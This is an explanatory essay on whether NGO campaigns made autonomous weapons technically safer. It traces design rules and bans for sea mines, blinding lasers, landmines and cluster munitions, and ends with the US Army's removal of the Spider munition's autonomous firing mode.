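# Can Civil Society Pressure Improve the Technical Safety of Autonomous Weapons?

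## The question, and how a campaign can reach a weapon's design

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human approval after a person activates it. Some warship guns that shoot down incoming missiles already work this way, as do some drones that circle an area looking for enemy radars. Since 2012 a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) has pressed governments for a treaty on such weapons. Several of its leading members had earlier campaigned against landmines and cluster munitions, which are shells, rockets and bombs that scatter many smaller explosives (submunitions) over a wide area.

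These campaigns are examples of civil society pressure, meaning organised efforts by NGOs, researchers, investors or employees to change what governments and arms makers do. Their effect on treaties is easier to see than their effect on the weapons themselves. Suppose a government faces protests because its landmines kill farmers years after a war. It might order a new mine that stops working when its battery runs out after a few months, or keep the old mine but lay it only behind guarded fences. It might also leave its mines in the warehouse because allies and voters would object to their use, or change nothing and wait for the protests to fade. All but the last could help farmers, but only the first makes the mine itself safer.

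### Design, use and stigma

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war, describes how autonomous weapons operate. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors pick up heat, movement, shape, weight or radio signals. The weapon strikes when these match a "target profile", a general description such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user does not choose the particular target and probably will not know in advance exactly when or where the weapon will strike.

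The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) uses almost the same definition, and it counts a weapon as autonomous even when an operator can step in and stop it. Having a human in the loop is stricter, because a person must approve each attack. A homing missile that a soldier fires at one chosen tank is not autonomous under either definition, however advanced its guidance.

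Technical safety is how reliably a weapon's design prevents harm to people or things its users did not mean to harm, including harm from malfunction. A ship's missile-defence gun that holds its fire when an airliner passes is, in that respect, technically safe. According to the ICRC, the target profile must describe only lawful targets, the sensor must read the scene correctly, the software or fuse must act properly on the reading, and the shot must land where it should. The Department of Defense has a longer list of things that can go wrong, including coding errors, jamming, decoys and confusion between operator and machine. For the department, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, not avoiding all risk by never attacking. Somebody has to decide what is acceptable, and a campaign might influence that decision.

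A design rule is a requirement on how a weapon is built, for example that every mine must contain a timer that blows it up. A use limit restricts where, when, against whom or on whose authority a weapon may be used, for example an order to lay mines only inside a guarded fence. *Amended Protocol II* (1996), an international agreement on mines, lets armies that lay antipersonnel mines by hand either use mines with parts that limit how long they stay active, or mark, fence and guard the field. The choice matters because a mine's battery goes flat whoever holds the ground, while a fence needs people to maintain it. The negotiators recognized this and excused an army from its fencing duties where an enemy attack had driven it off the ground. But a fence protects people from the mines an army already owns, and a design rule often does nothing about those until someone replaces them.

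The two kinds of rule can be hard to tell apart when a weapon relies on software. ICRC (2021) observed that many remote-controlled weapons can already find and track targets unaided, so an update, or merely a change of military doctrine, could make them autonomous. Keeping a human in the loop may then depend on hardware, a setting, or standing orders.

Stigma is the shared view that a weapon is unacceptable, which makes it politically harder to have or use. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines denounces any use of antipersonnel mines and urges others to do so in order to "further stigmatize them". A newsletter article, Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), credits the 1997 ban on these mines with making the weapon shameful, and notes that for years even the major powers outside the ban largely avoided using it. If that is right, stigma protected many people without any change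 to the mines themselves.

### Why a landmine counts

Victim activation means that the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle sets off a detonation, with no operator deciding. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 uses it as the defining feature of a mine. With a pressure-plate mine, a soldier buries it, arms it and leaves. The plate is the sensor, and the target profile is a single number, the weight needed to push the plate down. Anyone heavy enough matches that profile, whether soldier or farmer, and the mine may still work twenty years later.

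For this reason the ICRC calls such mines "rudimentary autonomous weapons", and separates them from mines that an operator detonates by command. The Department of Defense excludes mines from its directive, although its definition of an autonomous weapon seems to fit many of them. A mine stays in place, senses one or two things and does not distinguish soldiers from children, so the history of mines is more useful for understanding timers, fences and batteries than software that recognises targets. But it does provide decades of evidence on weapons that attack with nobody watching, and that evidence is still accumulating. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that new use, production and acquisition of antipersonnel mines contributed to at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the highest total since 2020.

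Engineers can limit how long a mine or submunition stays live in three ways, each defined in *Amended Protocol II*. A self-destructing weapon blows up after a set time. A self-neutralising one has a built-in mechanism that makes it inoperable without an explosion. A self-deactivating one becomes inoperable when an essential component, such as a battery, runs out for good. Self-deactivation is a natural back-up to a self-destruct timer because it only requires the battery to run out, while the timer has to work properly. Suppose the timer fails in one mine in twenty, and the battery outlasts its due date in one in fifty. If the two faults are independent, one mine in a thousand stays live (1/20 × 1/50). If they share a cause, such as a bad production batch, the figure could be much higher.

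The dud rate, the usual measure for cluster munitions, is the share of munitions that fail to explode as intended and stay dangerous on the ground. A rocket that scatters 500 submunitions with a dud rate of 4 per cent leaves 20 duds, and a hundred such rockets leave 2,000. Failure rates for mines designed to expire are easy to confuse with dud rates, but they measure the share of mines that can still explode after they should have expired.

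### The campaigners and the treaties

Six NGOs founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1992: Human Rights Watch, Physicians for Human Rights, the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, the Mines Advisory Group, Handicap International and Medico International. The ICBL shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams. By then it had grown to over 1,000 groups in more than 60 countries, according to *International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, the history published with the prize. Its sister campaign, the Cluster Munition Coalition, launched in 2003. The two merged in 2011 but kept their campaigns separate.

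Human Rights Watch, a New York-based NGO, links all of these efforts. It helped found both coalitions, and from 2012 to 2021 it coordinated Stop Killer Robots, the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots formed in October 2012 and now reports more than 300 member organisations in over 75 countries. Other veterans of the mine campaign, including Mines Action Canada, sit on its steering committee. Because the same people carried their methods from one weapon to the next, the campaigns are not independent experiments.

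Governments gave the ICRC a formal role in the Geneva Conventions, the core treaties on the conduct of war, so it is not an ordinary NGO, but it does argue publicly for new weapons law. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, it says its method starts from a weapon's actual or foreseeable effects on civilians and combatants.

These organizations have rarely asked for a safer version of the weapon they oppose. The ICBL wanted antipersonnel mines eliminated. The ICRC wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to require features such as timely deactivation in the rest. Where a safer design did emerge, governments may have offered it in place of a ban.

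The main agreements, in order, are these.

| Year | Agreement | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1907 | Hague Convention VIII | Design rules and use limits for contact mines at sea |
| 1980 | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), with Protocol II | Early restrictions on landmines and booby-traps |
| 1995 | CCW Protocol IV | Ban on lasers specifically designed to blind permanently |
| 1996 | CCW Amended Protocol II | Design rules and use limits for landmines, with no general ban |
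| 1997 | Mine Ban Treaty | Ban on antipersonnel mines, in force from 1 March 1999 |
| 2008 | Convention on Cluster Munitions | Ban on most cluster munitions, with an exemption for certain designs |

The CCW decides by consensus, so any one government can block a proposal. Its 1996 rules on mines disappointed campaigners, and that October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a complete ban, outside the UN process. They did, and the Mine Ban Treaty now has 162 members, according to Global Rift. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) puts membership of the cluster munition treaty at 124.

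The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reports in *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons* that Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025, the first withdrawal by any state from a humanitarian arms control treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had all left the Mine Ban Treaty by 20 February 2026, citing security concerns over Russia's war in Ukraine. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers 2026) previewed another round of talks on such a treaty, which governments had scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026.

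### Four routes to the design office

Campaigners do not design weapons, so they have to influence someone who can instruct the engineers who do. The longest route runs through a treaty. Campaigners persuade governments, negotiators write a design rule, defence ministries copy it into their specifications, and engineers build to it. A government can drop out at any stage, and a country that never joins the treaty has no duty to follow the rule. A ban affects design less directly. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty undertake never to develop or produce antipersonnel mines, so their engineers have no such mines to improve. But the ban covers only munitions set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact. Engineers may still build a similar weapon that an operator detonates, and a ministry that still wants the military effect has a reason to ask for one.

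A national legislature can act without waiting for rival powers. It can refuse money for a weapon, attach conditions to the money, or ban purchases and exports by law. ICRC (2021) mentions national moratoria on developing or buying autonomous weapons as a possible complement to a treaty. But legislators seldom write engineering specifications, so the effect of their conditions on a weapon's design depends largely on how the ministry interprets them.

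The ministry's own purchasing standard affects engineers' work most directly. Under the Department of Defense's directive, an autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commanders intend or, if it cannot, stop or request further input from the operator. Three senior officials must approve most new types before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Treaties on new technology are rarely this detailed, but the directive is easier to undo. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and the department can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

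Finally, campaigners can press the companies, their investors and their staff. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation on the steering committee of Stop Killer Robots, addresses investment in arms producers as part of its disarmament work. The campaign has also collected signatures for a pledge not to take part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*. Investors who give in to this pressure sell their shares, and engineers leave the project. Neither response changes the weapon's design, and the work may pass to people who care less. But a manufacturer might add a safety feature to keep its investors and engineers.

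### Telling a campaign's effect from other causes

A weapon that becomes safer after a campaign may not have become safer because of it. One check is whether the change came long enough after the pressure for someone to have decided on it in response, which can mean years for a weapon with a long development programme. The first version of the US directive dates from 21 November 2012, only a month or so after Stop Killer Robots formed, so the coalition can hardly have been the main reason for it. Outside influence is still possible, since the ICRC had voiced its concerns publicly in 2011.

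Documents that state the reason for a change are better evidence than dates. In the preamble to the Mine Ban Treaty, governments stressed the role of "public conscience" and recognised the efforts of the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement and the ICBL. Even allowing for the politeness of preambles, this is strong evidence that campaigners helped bring about the treaty, but it is not evidence that they changed any particular fuse or battery. Evidence of that would be a budget request, contract or test requirement that gives the treaty or public concern as the reason for the part. The stated purpose of the US directive, by contrast, is to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks, and it does not mention campaigners.

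Militaries may also make weapons safer for reasons other than campaign pressure, and the most persistent of these rival explanations is the danger to their own troops. An army that may have to advance across its own minefield has good reason to want mines that expire. Likewise, ICRC (2021) noted that the strict limits militaries already place on autonomous weapons can help protect "friendly forces" as well as civilians. Armies also have their own reasons to want accurate bombs, which save ammunition and aircraft regardless of their effect on civilians nearby. The best evidence of a campaign's influence therefore comes from cases where the change brought the army little benefit or made it give up something it wanted to keep.

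The effect of a ban is hardest to judge when the weapon was never fielded. The ICRC ranks the 1995 ban on blinding lasers among the most successful because governments agreed to it before any army had fielded the weapon. The ICRC may well be right, but with no blinding lasers in service, there is no earlier design to compare and no way to observe how many armies would have bought them without the ban.

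## Treaty texts that required safer designs

Governments wrote design rules for unattended weapons long before anyone campaigned against landmines. At the 1907 Hague peace conference, they agreed on a convention about sea mines that explode when a ship strikes them. Britain had pressed for limits after mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 drifted into shipping lanes and sank neutral ships. In the preamble, the governments conceded that they could not forbid such mines and undertook to restrict them to protect "peaceful navigation".

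### Sea mines and torpedoes, 1907

A mine laid without an anchor had to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it stopped controlling it. An anchored mine had to become harmless as soon as it broke loose, which engineers could achieve with a switch that depends on tension in the mooring cable. A torpedo had to become harmless once it had missed. Powers whose mines did not meet these requirements promised to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline.

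Human Rights Watch now treats the one-hour rule as a precedent for autonomous weapons. In *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, Bonnie Docherty told governments that the rule implied sea mines were unacceptably dangerous without human control. She described it as covering all sea mines, but it applies only to those without anchors. An anchored mine could lawfully stay live for months without human control, because the parties promised only to "do their utmost" to make it harmless within a limited time. The negotiators of 1907 accepted a weapon that acted alone if it stayed where its user had put it, but were much stricter about one that drifted.

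The convention applied only when every country in a war had joined it. According to a later legal study, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the convention has never strictly applied in any war, though it did influence the customary law on sea mines. It also covers only mines that explode on contact, which excludes modern influence mines that respond to a ship's magnetic field or sound. A rule that names a mechanism can stop applying when engineers change the mechanism, and a treaty on weapons that run on software would face the same problem.

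### Blinding lasers, 1995

Trading nations' own interest in safe sea lanes is enough to explain the 1907 rules, but campaigners did far more to bring about the ban on blinding lasers. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), written by an ICRC lawyer who witnessed the negotiations, starts its account in 1986, when Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring the use of laser weapons against people illegal. Most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC then held four expert meetings on laser engineering, eye injuries and the effects of sudden blindness, and in 1994 it published a brochure with gassed soldiers of the First World War on the cover.

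In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published a report on American laser programmes, ten of them active or dormant. The United States had been the only country to oppose a protocol outright in the preparatory talks. According to Doswald-Beck, the report, the press comment on it and further approaches from the ICRC prompted a high-level Department of Defense study. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened, the department announced that it would prohibit lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness.

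Delegates then argued over the word "specifically". The Americans said it would cover a laser even if blinding was only one of its functions. The French took it to mean "exclusively", and the British preferred "primarily". At the ICRC's urging, the negotiators wrote the American meaning into the text, so the ban covers lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

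The protocol gave engineers little technical guidance. Nobody suggested limits on power or other technical characteristics. The only number in the protocol is its threshold for blindness, vision worse than 20/200, which means the victim cannot see at 20 feet what a normally sighted person sees at 200. One delegation said its weapons designers needed a figure. A specialist in laser injuries advised against using 20/200 because it measures blurring of the kind that cataracts cause, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina.

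The protocol touches on safer design for the lasers that armies kept. States must take "all feasible precautions" against blinding people with range-finders and similar equipment, and some delegates said informally that these could include fitting eye-safe range-finders. But the text does not mention eye-safe range-finders, and it exempts blindness that results incidentally from legitimate use. Britain had warned that a stricter rule would force it to restrict its ordinary lasers, making other weapons less accurate.

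The clearest effect was on a weapon the US Army was about to buy, the Laser Countermeasure System. Soldiers would have mounted it on a rifle to disable enemy optics, and it could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away. The Pentagon ended the programme while the Vienna talks were still under way. Officials explained that the defence secretary wanted to take a lead in the talks by "swearing off" lasers meant to blind people. Because the government gave up a weapon its army wanted and cited the negotiations as the reason, this is unusually good evidence that outside pressure affected a weapons programme, although it led the Pentagon to cancel the weapon rather than make it safer.

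### Mines that expire, 1996

Lasers were a side issue at that conference. Doswald-Beck writes that governments had called it because of an outcry by NGOs and some political leaders over landmines. The talks on mines broke down in Vienna but ended in agreement in Geneva the next year. The resulting text, *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), has a Technical Annex that is closer to an engineering specification than anything in the other treaties.

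Metal detectors can barely detect mines made largely of plastic. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons therefore requires any antipersonnel mine produced after 1 January 1997 to return a signal at least as strong as that of 8 grams of iron in a single lump. Older mines must meet the same standard, if necessary by having metal attached in a way that is hard to remove. The protocol also bans mines that a detector's magnetic field sets off, and anti-handling devices (traps that explode when someone tampers with the mine) that could still work after the mine has stopped working. These rules help the people who clear minefields, including the army's own engineers.

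The Annex sets two limits on how long mines stay live. They apply to all antipersonnel mines scattered by aircraft, artillery or rockets, and to hand-laid ones outside a marked and guarded area. At most 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, such as a battery that runs out, so that at most one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

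If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may still be live a month later, but no more than ten after four months. If the timer only just meets its limit, the battery must disable at least 99% of the mines the timer missed. The standard is therefore stricter for this back-up than for the timer.

Compliance with the rule is hard to prove. A tester who wanted to be 95 per cent sure of meeting the one-in-1,000 limit would have to lay about 3,000 mines and find none working after 120 days. The Annex does not specify a test or sample size, or provide for an inspector. Governments report to each other once a year on the steps they have taken.

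The limits also had generous exceptions. Besides relying on fences, an army could delay applying the lifetime rules to existing stocks for up to nine years after the protocol took effect in December 1998. Belarus cited this clause when it joined in 2004, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Scatterable anti-vehicle mines must have self-destruction and a back-up only "to the extent feasible", and no reliability percentage applies to them.

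The United States was a leading advocate of expiring mines and already had scatterable mines with both a timer and a battery that ran down. The rule therefore cost the United States little, while countries with older stocks had to buy new mines or build fences.

### Why the Mine Ban Treaty made no exception

When governments met in Oslo in September 1997 to finish negotiating a complete ban on antipersonnel mines, the United States asked to keep the short-lived ones it packed with anti-tank mines. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign the treaty.

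An exception for self-destructing mines would have conflicted with the ban treaty's basic definition. The 1996 protocol counts a mine as antipersonnel only if it is "primarily designed" for a person to set off. The ban treaty dropped the word "primarily", which had left room to argue that a mine had some other main purpose. The treaty therefore covers any mine designed for a person to set off, however briefly the mine stays live. A self-destructing mine meets that definition as soon as it arms, and until it expires it is as indiscriminate as any other.

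There were also practical objections to an exception for expiring mines. The 1996 limits allowed up to a tenth of the mines to fail to expire on time, and only the army that owned them could check whether they met that limit. The exception would also have let rich countries keep their mines while asking poorer ones to destroy the only kind they could afford. The ICBL had campaigned for a ban with no exceptions, partly so that any use would clearly be a violation.

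By insisting on this, campaigners accepted a treaty that sets no standard for the antipersonnel mines of countries outside it. The United States, China, India and Russia are still subject to the design rules of 1996.

### Five conditions for a submunition

A decade later, campaigners were ready to argue about weapon design. In November 2006 the CCW's members rejected a proposal to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, and Norway announced that it would start separate talks. Grethe Lauglo Østern (2025) recalls in *M85 study revisited* that hardly any government was then defending submunitions without a self-destruct mechanism. The dispute was over newer types, as many governments wanted to exempt submunitions that self-destruct and some proposed a maximum failure rate of 1 per cent.

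Both proposals relied on the M85, a small submunition that many regarded as the best available. Producers' tests had shown failure rates as low as 1 per cent, and Norway itself had bought it. Østern's organisation, Norwegian People's Aid, worked with the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and Colin King, a bomb disposal expert, to study how it had performed in Lebanon in 2006. They found a dud rate of around 10 per cent. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009), a UN researcher's history of the negotiations, credits independent research funded by Norway and other governments with helping change how diplomats saw the weapon.

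Østern's slides for the negotiators, *Basing Policy Responses on Field Realities*, added an argument that did not depend on the M85's true failure rate. British forces had fired about 100,000 M85s around Basra in 2003. Even if only 1 per cent had failed, about 1,000 live explosives would have remained in and around the city.

In Dublin in May 2008, 107 governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions with neither exemption. Under Article 2(2)(c), a weapon that releases explosive submunitions escapes the ban only if it meets all five of these conditions:

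1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
4. Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism.
5. Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The article's stated purpose is to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks from unexploded submunitions. Limits on number and weight serve both aims, since a shell has room for only a few heavy submunitions. An inspector can also check most of the listed requirements by taking one munition apart. Establishing a 1 per cent failure rate takes thousands of test firings, which may still not predict the rate in war.

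The effect is clearest in actual weapons. Human Rights Watch's *The Path to an Absolute Ban on Cluster Munitions* (2010) gives the numbers for the M85 shell and the CBU-105, an American bomb for attacking groups of armoured vehicles. The German SMArt 155 represents the sensor-fuzed artillery shells.

| Condition | M85 artillery shell | SMArt 155 shell | CBU-105 bomb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than ten submunitions | No (49 or 63) | Yes (2) | No (10 canisters, 40 warheads) |
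| Each over 4 kg | No (about 0.3 kg) | Yes (about 6.5 kg) | No (about 3.4 kg per warhead) |
| Detects and engages a single target | No | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic self-destruct | No (burning fuse) | Yes | Yes, as reported |
| Electronic self-deactivation | No | Yes | Yes, as reported |
| Result | Banned | Allowed | Banned |

The M85 fails every condition. It has a self-destruct mechanism, but the mechanism is a pyrotechnic fuse that burns for about 15 seconds. The SMArt shell releases two submunitions that float down over the target area, scan the ground with heat sensors and radar, and fire at a vehicle if they recognise one.

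The convention bans the CBU-105, even though the Department of Defense reported a failure rate below 1 per cent and three separate fail-safe mechanisms for it. The weapon drops ten canisters, each of which releases four "skeet" warheads with their own sensors. To be exempt, a weapon must have fewer than ten submunitions, and the CBU-105 has too many whether the canisters or the skeets are counted. A strict reading counts the 40 skeets, because the canisters weigh nearly 30 kilograms and the convention's ceiling for a submunition is 20 kilograms.

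A weapon must meet all five conditions because it could meet any one of them and still be dangerous. The American Hydra rocket carries only nine M73 submunitions, so it would pass if the number were the only test. But the M73 is small and unguided, and Human Rights Watch lists its failure rate as 4 per cent.

Condition 3 requires autonomy. To escape the ban, a submunition must find a target with its own sensors and attack it, and no operator approves the individual vehicle. That comes close to the definition of an autonomous weapon. Governments adopted the condition in a humanitarian treaty because the alternative was to scatter explosives over everything in the area, so target sensing was a safety feature for submunitions. The negotiators wrote almost no rules about attacks on the wrong target, though they wrote detailed ones for submunitions that find no target. The condition does not say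 how well a submunition must distinguish a tank from a bus or a tractor, and it sets no error rate for mistaken attacks.

### The protocol that failed in 2011

The largest owners of cluster munitions stayed out of the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The United States had resisted CCW negotiations on these weapons but reversed itself in 2007 in reaction to the Norwegian talks, according to *Cluster munitions and the CCW* by Article 36, a British NGO. The chair of the CCW negotiations had a text ready in 2011, the United Nations' *Draft Protocol on cluster munitions*.

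The draft banned cluster munitions produced before 1980. Newer ones could stay in service indefinitely if each submunition had just one safeguard, such as a self-destruct mechanism or a battery that ran out. A munition that left no more than 1 per cent unexploded was exempt altogether. Governments could keep using munitions that met none of these standards for eight years, and then for four more. The M85 shell and the CBU-105 would have remained legal.

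An earlier draft, circulated by the United Nations (2010), was stricter in requiring a self-destruct mechanism to arm separately from the main fuze. This matters for a submunition like the M85, where both depend on a single arming sequence. Østern counts at least 20 things that can go wrong before either is armed, any of which disables both. The requirement had been dropped by June 2011.

Phillip Spector argued the American case in *Now is the Time to Conclude a Legally Binding CCW Protocol* (2011) as the conference opened. He said that the countries that would not join the ban held 85 to 90 per cent of the world's stockpiles, and that the protocol was the only chance to bind them. The 1980 cut-off alone would prohibit over 2 million American cluster munitions containing more than 100 million submunitions, which he claimed was more than the convention had prohibited for all its members combined.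 The Arms Control Association reported at least tacit support from China, India, Israel, Russia and South Korea.

Human Rights Watch (2011) disputed the figures on behalf of the Cluster Munition Coalition. The convention's members had held nearly 200 million submunitions and had already destroyed more than 60 million. Nobody could verify the figure of 85 to 90 per cent, because Russia, China and most other owners had never disclosed their stocks. Munitions made before 1980 were near the end of their shelf life and would leave service anyway. Earlier that year, Docherty (2011) had put the declared American stockpile at nearly 730 million submunitions, so the 100 million that Spector offered to give up was about a seventh of it.

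Campaigners objected even more to what the draft allowed. In his *Statement on Chair's First Revised Draft CCW Protocol on Cluster Munitions* (2011), Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch attacked the 1 per cent exemption because it relied on a failure rate that the owner claimed and nobody confirmed. He added that no country outside the convention had described the protocol as a step towards joining it. Article 36's *Strong resistance to US-led effort to permit cluster bomb use* records that Lynn Bradach, whose son, a US marine, was killed by an unexploded American submunition in Iraq in 2003, also spoke against the draft. An online petition by the campaign group Avaaz passed half a million signatures within a week.

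The United Nations' *Draft Protocol on Cluster Munitions* (2011), the chair's revision of 23 November, partly met the critics' objections. Under its terms, owners were to take steps towards adding safeguards, reducing the number of submunitions in each weapon or otherwise lowering the number of duds. They were also to "endeavour" to give newly developed self-destructing submunitions a self-deactivating feature. The revision did not change the exemptions or the 12-year delay.

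On the last afternoon, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011), Spector offered to delete the provisions on use, so that nobody could read the protocol as permission to fire the weapons. Costa Rica, speaking for 50 countries, answered that the text would then not regulate use and would still permit production of munitions known to cause unacceptable harm. The CCW works by consensus, so this objection ended the protocol.

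### Whether to ask for safer weapons

The dispute over the 2011 protocol reflected an old disagreement among people who all said they wanted fewer civilian deaths. Some thought governments should demand better engineering from countries that will never accept a ban, while others thought such demands would do little for civilians and would make the weapon respectable again.

Campaigners base their case on what deminers find. In testimony on openparliament.ca, the British campaigner Simon Conway told Canadian MPs that southern Lebanon held huge numbers of submunitions whose self-destruct mechanisms had failed, and he called technical fixes "very problematic". The Lebanon study strongly supports him, at least on the M85. Defenders of design rules can answer that a safeguard which often fails is still better than none, and that standards can rise. Spector said that the protocol's technical annexes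 would adapt as technology improved. But the drafting history counts against him, because the one clause aimed at a known weakness, the shared arming sequence, was dropped.

The argument about legitimacy is harder to settle. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2011) warned that the protocol would "re-legitimize a banned class of weapons" in some people's eyes and might increase their use. Human Rights Watch added that governments had never before adopted a lower humanitarian standard after a higher one, and that the stigma of a full ban restrained even countries that had not joined it. France, a party to the convention, thought this argument showed little faith in the ban. Its delegate said that a limit on emissions of a gas does not legitimise pollution up to that limit.

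Landmines offer a partial test, and the result favours France. Governments adopted weak design rules in 1996 and a full ban the following year, so the rules did not make landmines acceptable enough to keep them legal. Disappointment with the rules helped start the talks on a ban. Campaigners could reply that a weak rule adopted after a ban gives governments a reason not to join the ban or to leave it. Lithuania gave such a reason in its notification of withdrawal from the cluster munition convention, which cited "enhanced safety mechanisms and self-destruct features" in newer munitions. Østern replied that no such munitions exist. This is one case, and Lithuania was also worried about Russia, but it shows that a government can use the promise of safer technology to justify leaving a ban.

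The campaigners' argument is less convincing for countries that were never going to join. Human Rights Watch argued that the protocol was weaker than existing American policy and would require nothing new of the United States. But a national policy is easier to abandon than a treaty. Although Congress banned exports of unreliable cluster munitions in 2007, the United States has since sent Ukraine large quantities of M42 and M46 submunitions, which have no self-destruct mechanism. The 2011 draft would have prohibited transferring such submunitions as soon as it took effect. The United States might never have ratified it, but if it had, it would have had to break or leave the treaty to send them.

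## The Spider munition: a US weapon that lost its autonomous mode

The United States did not join the Mine Ban Treaty, but in November 1997, about two months after other governments adopted its text, the US Army asked companies to propose a replacement for antipersonnel mines that stay live indefinitely. The result was Spider, a field of grenade launchers that a soldier controls by radio. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Spider XM-7 Network Command Munition* (2008), the Army started the programme to "address humanitarian concerns while still meeting essential military requirements". For about a decade the design included a mode in which the launchers fired without a soldier's approval. The Army removed that mode in 2008, and government records give an unusually full account of the removal.

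### How Spider worked

Soldiers place up to 63 control units by hand. Each unit holds six small grenade launchers, so a full field has 378 launchers, and tripwires run out from each unit. When someone touches a wire, the unit sends a radio signal to an operator at a portable control station. The operator decides whether the person is a target and can then fire one or more grenades, choose a non-lethal round, or do nothing. If nobody fires, the soldiers can collect the units and use them again, and the operator can order the munitions to destroy themselves.

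The second mode, which went by several names, including "battlefield override" and "target activation", was a software feature. Once the operator had switched it on, a unit fired as soon as someone touched its tripwire. The operator could take back control at any time, according to Pentagon reports that Human Rights Watch quoted in *Development and Production of New Landmines*. While the mode was on, Spider was an antipersonnel mine as the Mine Ban Treaty defines one, and an autonomous weapon with a tripwire for a sensor.

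The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers, wanted the override, which lets each unit respond to its own tripwire without radio. The Pentagon told Congress in April 2001 that, in their judgement, Spider without it would be "insufficient to meet tactical operational conditions and electronic countermeasures". Electronic countermeasures here mainly means jamming. Spider's warnings and firing commands travel by radio, so without the override, an enemy who jams the link can walk through the field while the operator sees nothing. The worry was reasonable, because testers found in 2007 that jamming did affect a unit's ability to control the field. But jamming would presumably also have stopped the operator from switching the override off while the weapon was firing at anyone who came near.

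The Joint Chiefs did not specify the "tactical operational conditions". An Army magazine quoted in The American Prospect's *Along Came Spider* (2006) gave the example of an operator who already knows or expects that the enemy is present. *Along Came Spider* pointed out that the Army magazine did not explain who would make that judgement, or on what criteria.

### Campaigners and Congress, 2005 to 2007

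The Army spent $135 million developing Spider between fiscal years 1999 and 2004, and by 2005 it planned to spend another $390 million on 1,620 systems and 186,300 munitions. Human Rights Watch first raised the override publicly in connection with Matrix, a related weapon that used Spider's technology to let a soldier with a laptop set off Claymore mines, which spray steel fragments in one direction. The Army reportedly planned to send 25 Matrix systems to Iraq. In February 2005 Human Rights Watch asked whether civilians could set the mines off by accident. The Army's programme manager replied that Matrix used no tripwires and that operators identified targets by sight, but did not make clear whether it had an override.

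That August, Human Rights Watch (2005) warned that the Pentagon was about to produce antipersonnel mines for the first time since 1997, with a decision on Spider due in December. The US Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of human rights, religious and veterans' groups, also opposed Spider. Its coordinator, Scott Stedjan, called the weapon "another conventional landmine".

Richard Kidd, the State Department official in charge of weapons removal, had already answered the coalition in an open letter in June. He argued that Spider would not add to the world's landmine problem because its munitions destroyed or deactivated themselves. Mark Hiznay of Human Rights Watch objected in The NewStandard that, with the override on, anyone could accidentally set off the weapon until soldiers deactivated it or its time ran out. Kidd's argument did not address that danger, because a timer does not protect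 someone who walks into the field while the weapon is live.

At the end of December 2005, Congress ordered the Army to study the possible indiscriminate effects of new landmine technologies before making any production decision. According to Human Rights Watch (2006), Congress gave the order because of the override. The order slowed the Army only a little. On 30 June 2006, the Army signed a $31 million contract for initial low-rate production, although by August the Pentagon had still not given Congress the study. It is unclear how the Army reconciled the contract with the order. In March 2007, it raised the contract's value to $116 million.

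On 1 August 2006, Senators Patrick Leahy, a Democrat, and Arlen Specter, a Republican, introduced the Victim-Activated Landmine Abolition Act, which would have barred the government from buying any weapon designed to be set off by its victim. Their speeches in the Congressional Record (2006) relied heavily on Spider. Leahy praised the Pentagon for developing man-in-the-loop technology that was "ready to be deployed", and Specter argued that the country therefore no longer needed victim-activated mines. Leahy also wanted such weapons to be stigmatised, as poison gas had been. The US Conference of Catholic Bishops supported the bill, according to the Catholic magazine America, but it did not pass.

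The Senate Appropriations Committee, which controlled the money, had more success. The Army had asked for funds to buy 125 more Spider systems. In September 2007, in *Senate Report 110-155*, which accompanied the defence budget for fiscal year 2008 (October 2007 to September 2008), the committee wrote that it supported a system in which munitions are "only activated upon direct command of an operator", and that it continued to have "strong concerns" about the feature that would keep Spider running without one. It added that the Army had already had "ample opportunity" to look for another solution, such as using newer communications equipment to let operators control the field from further away.

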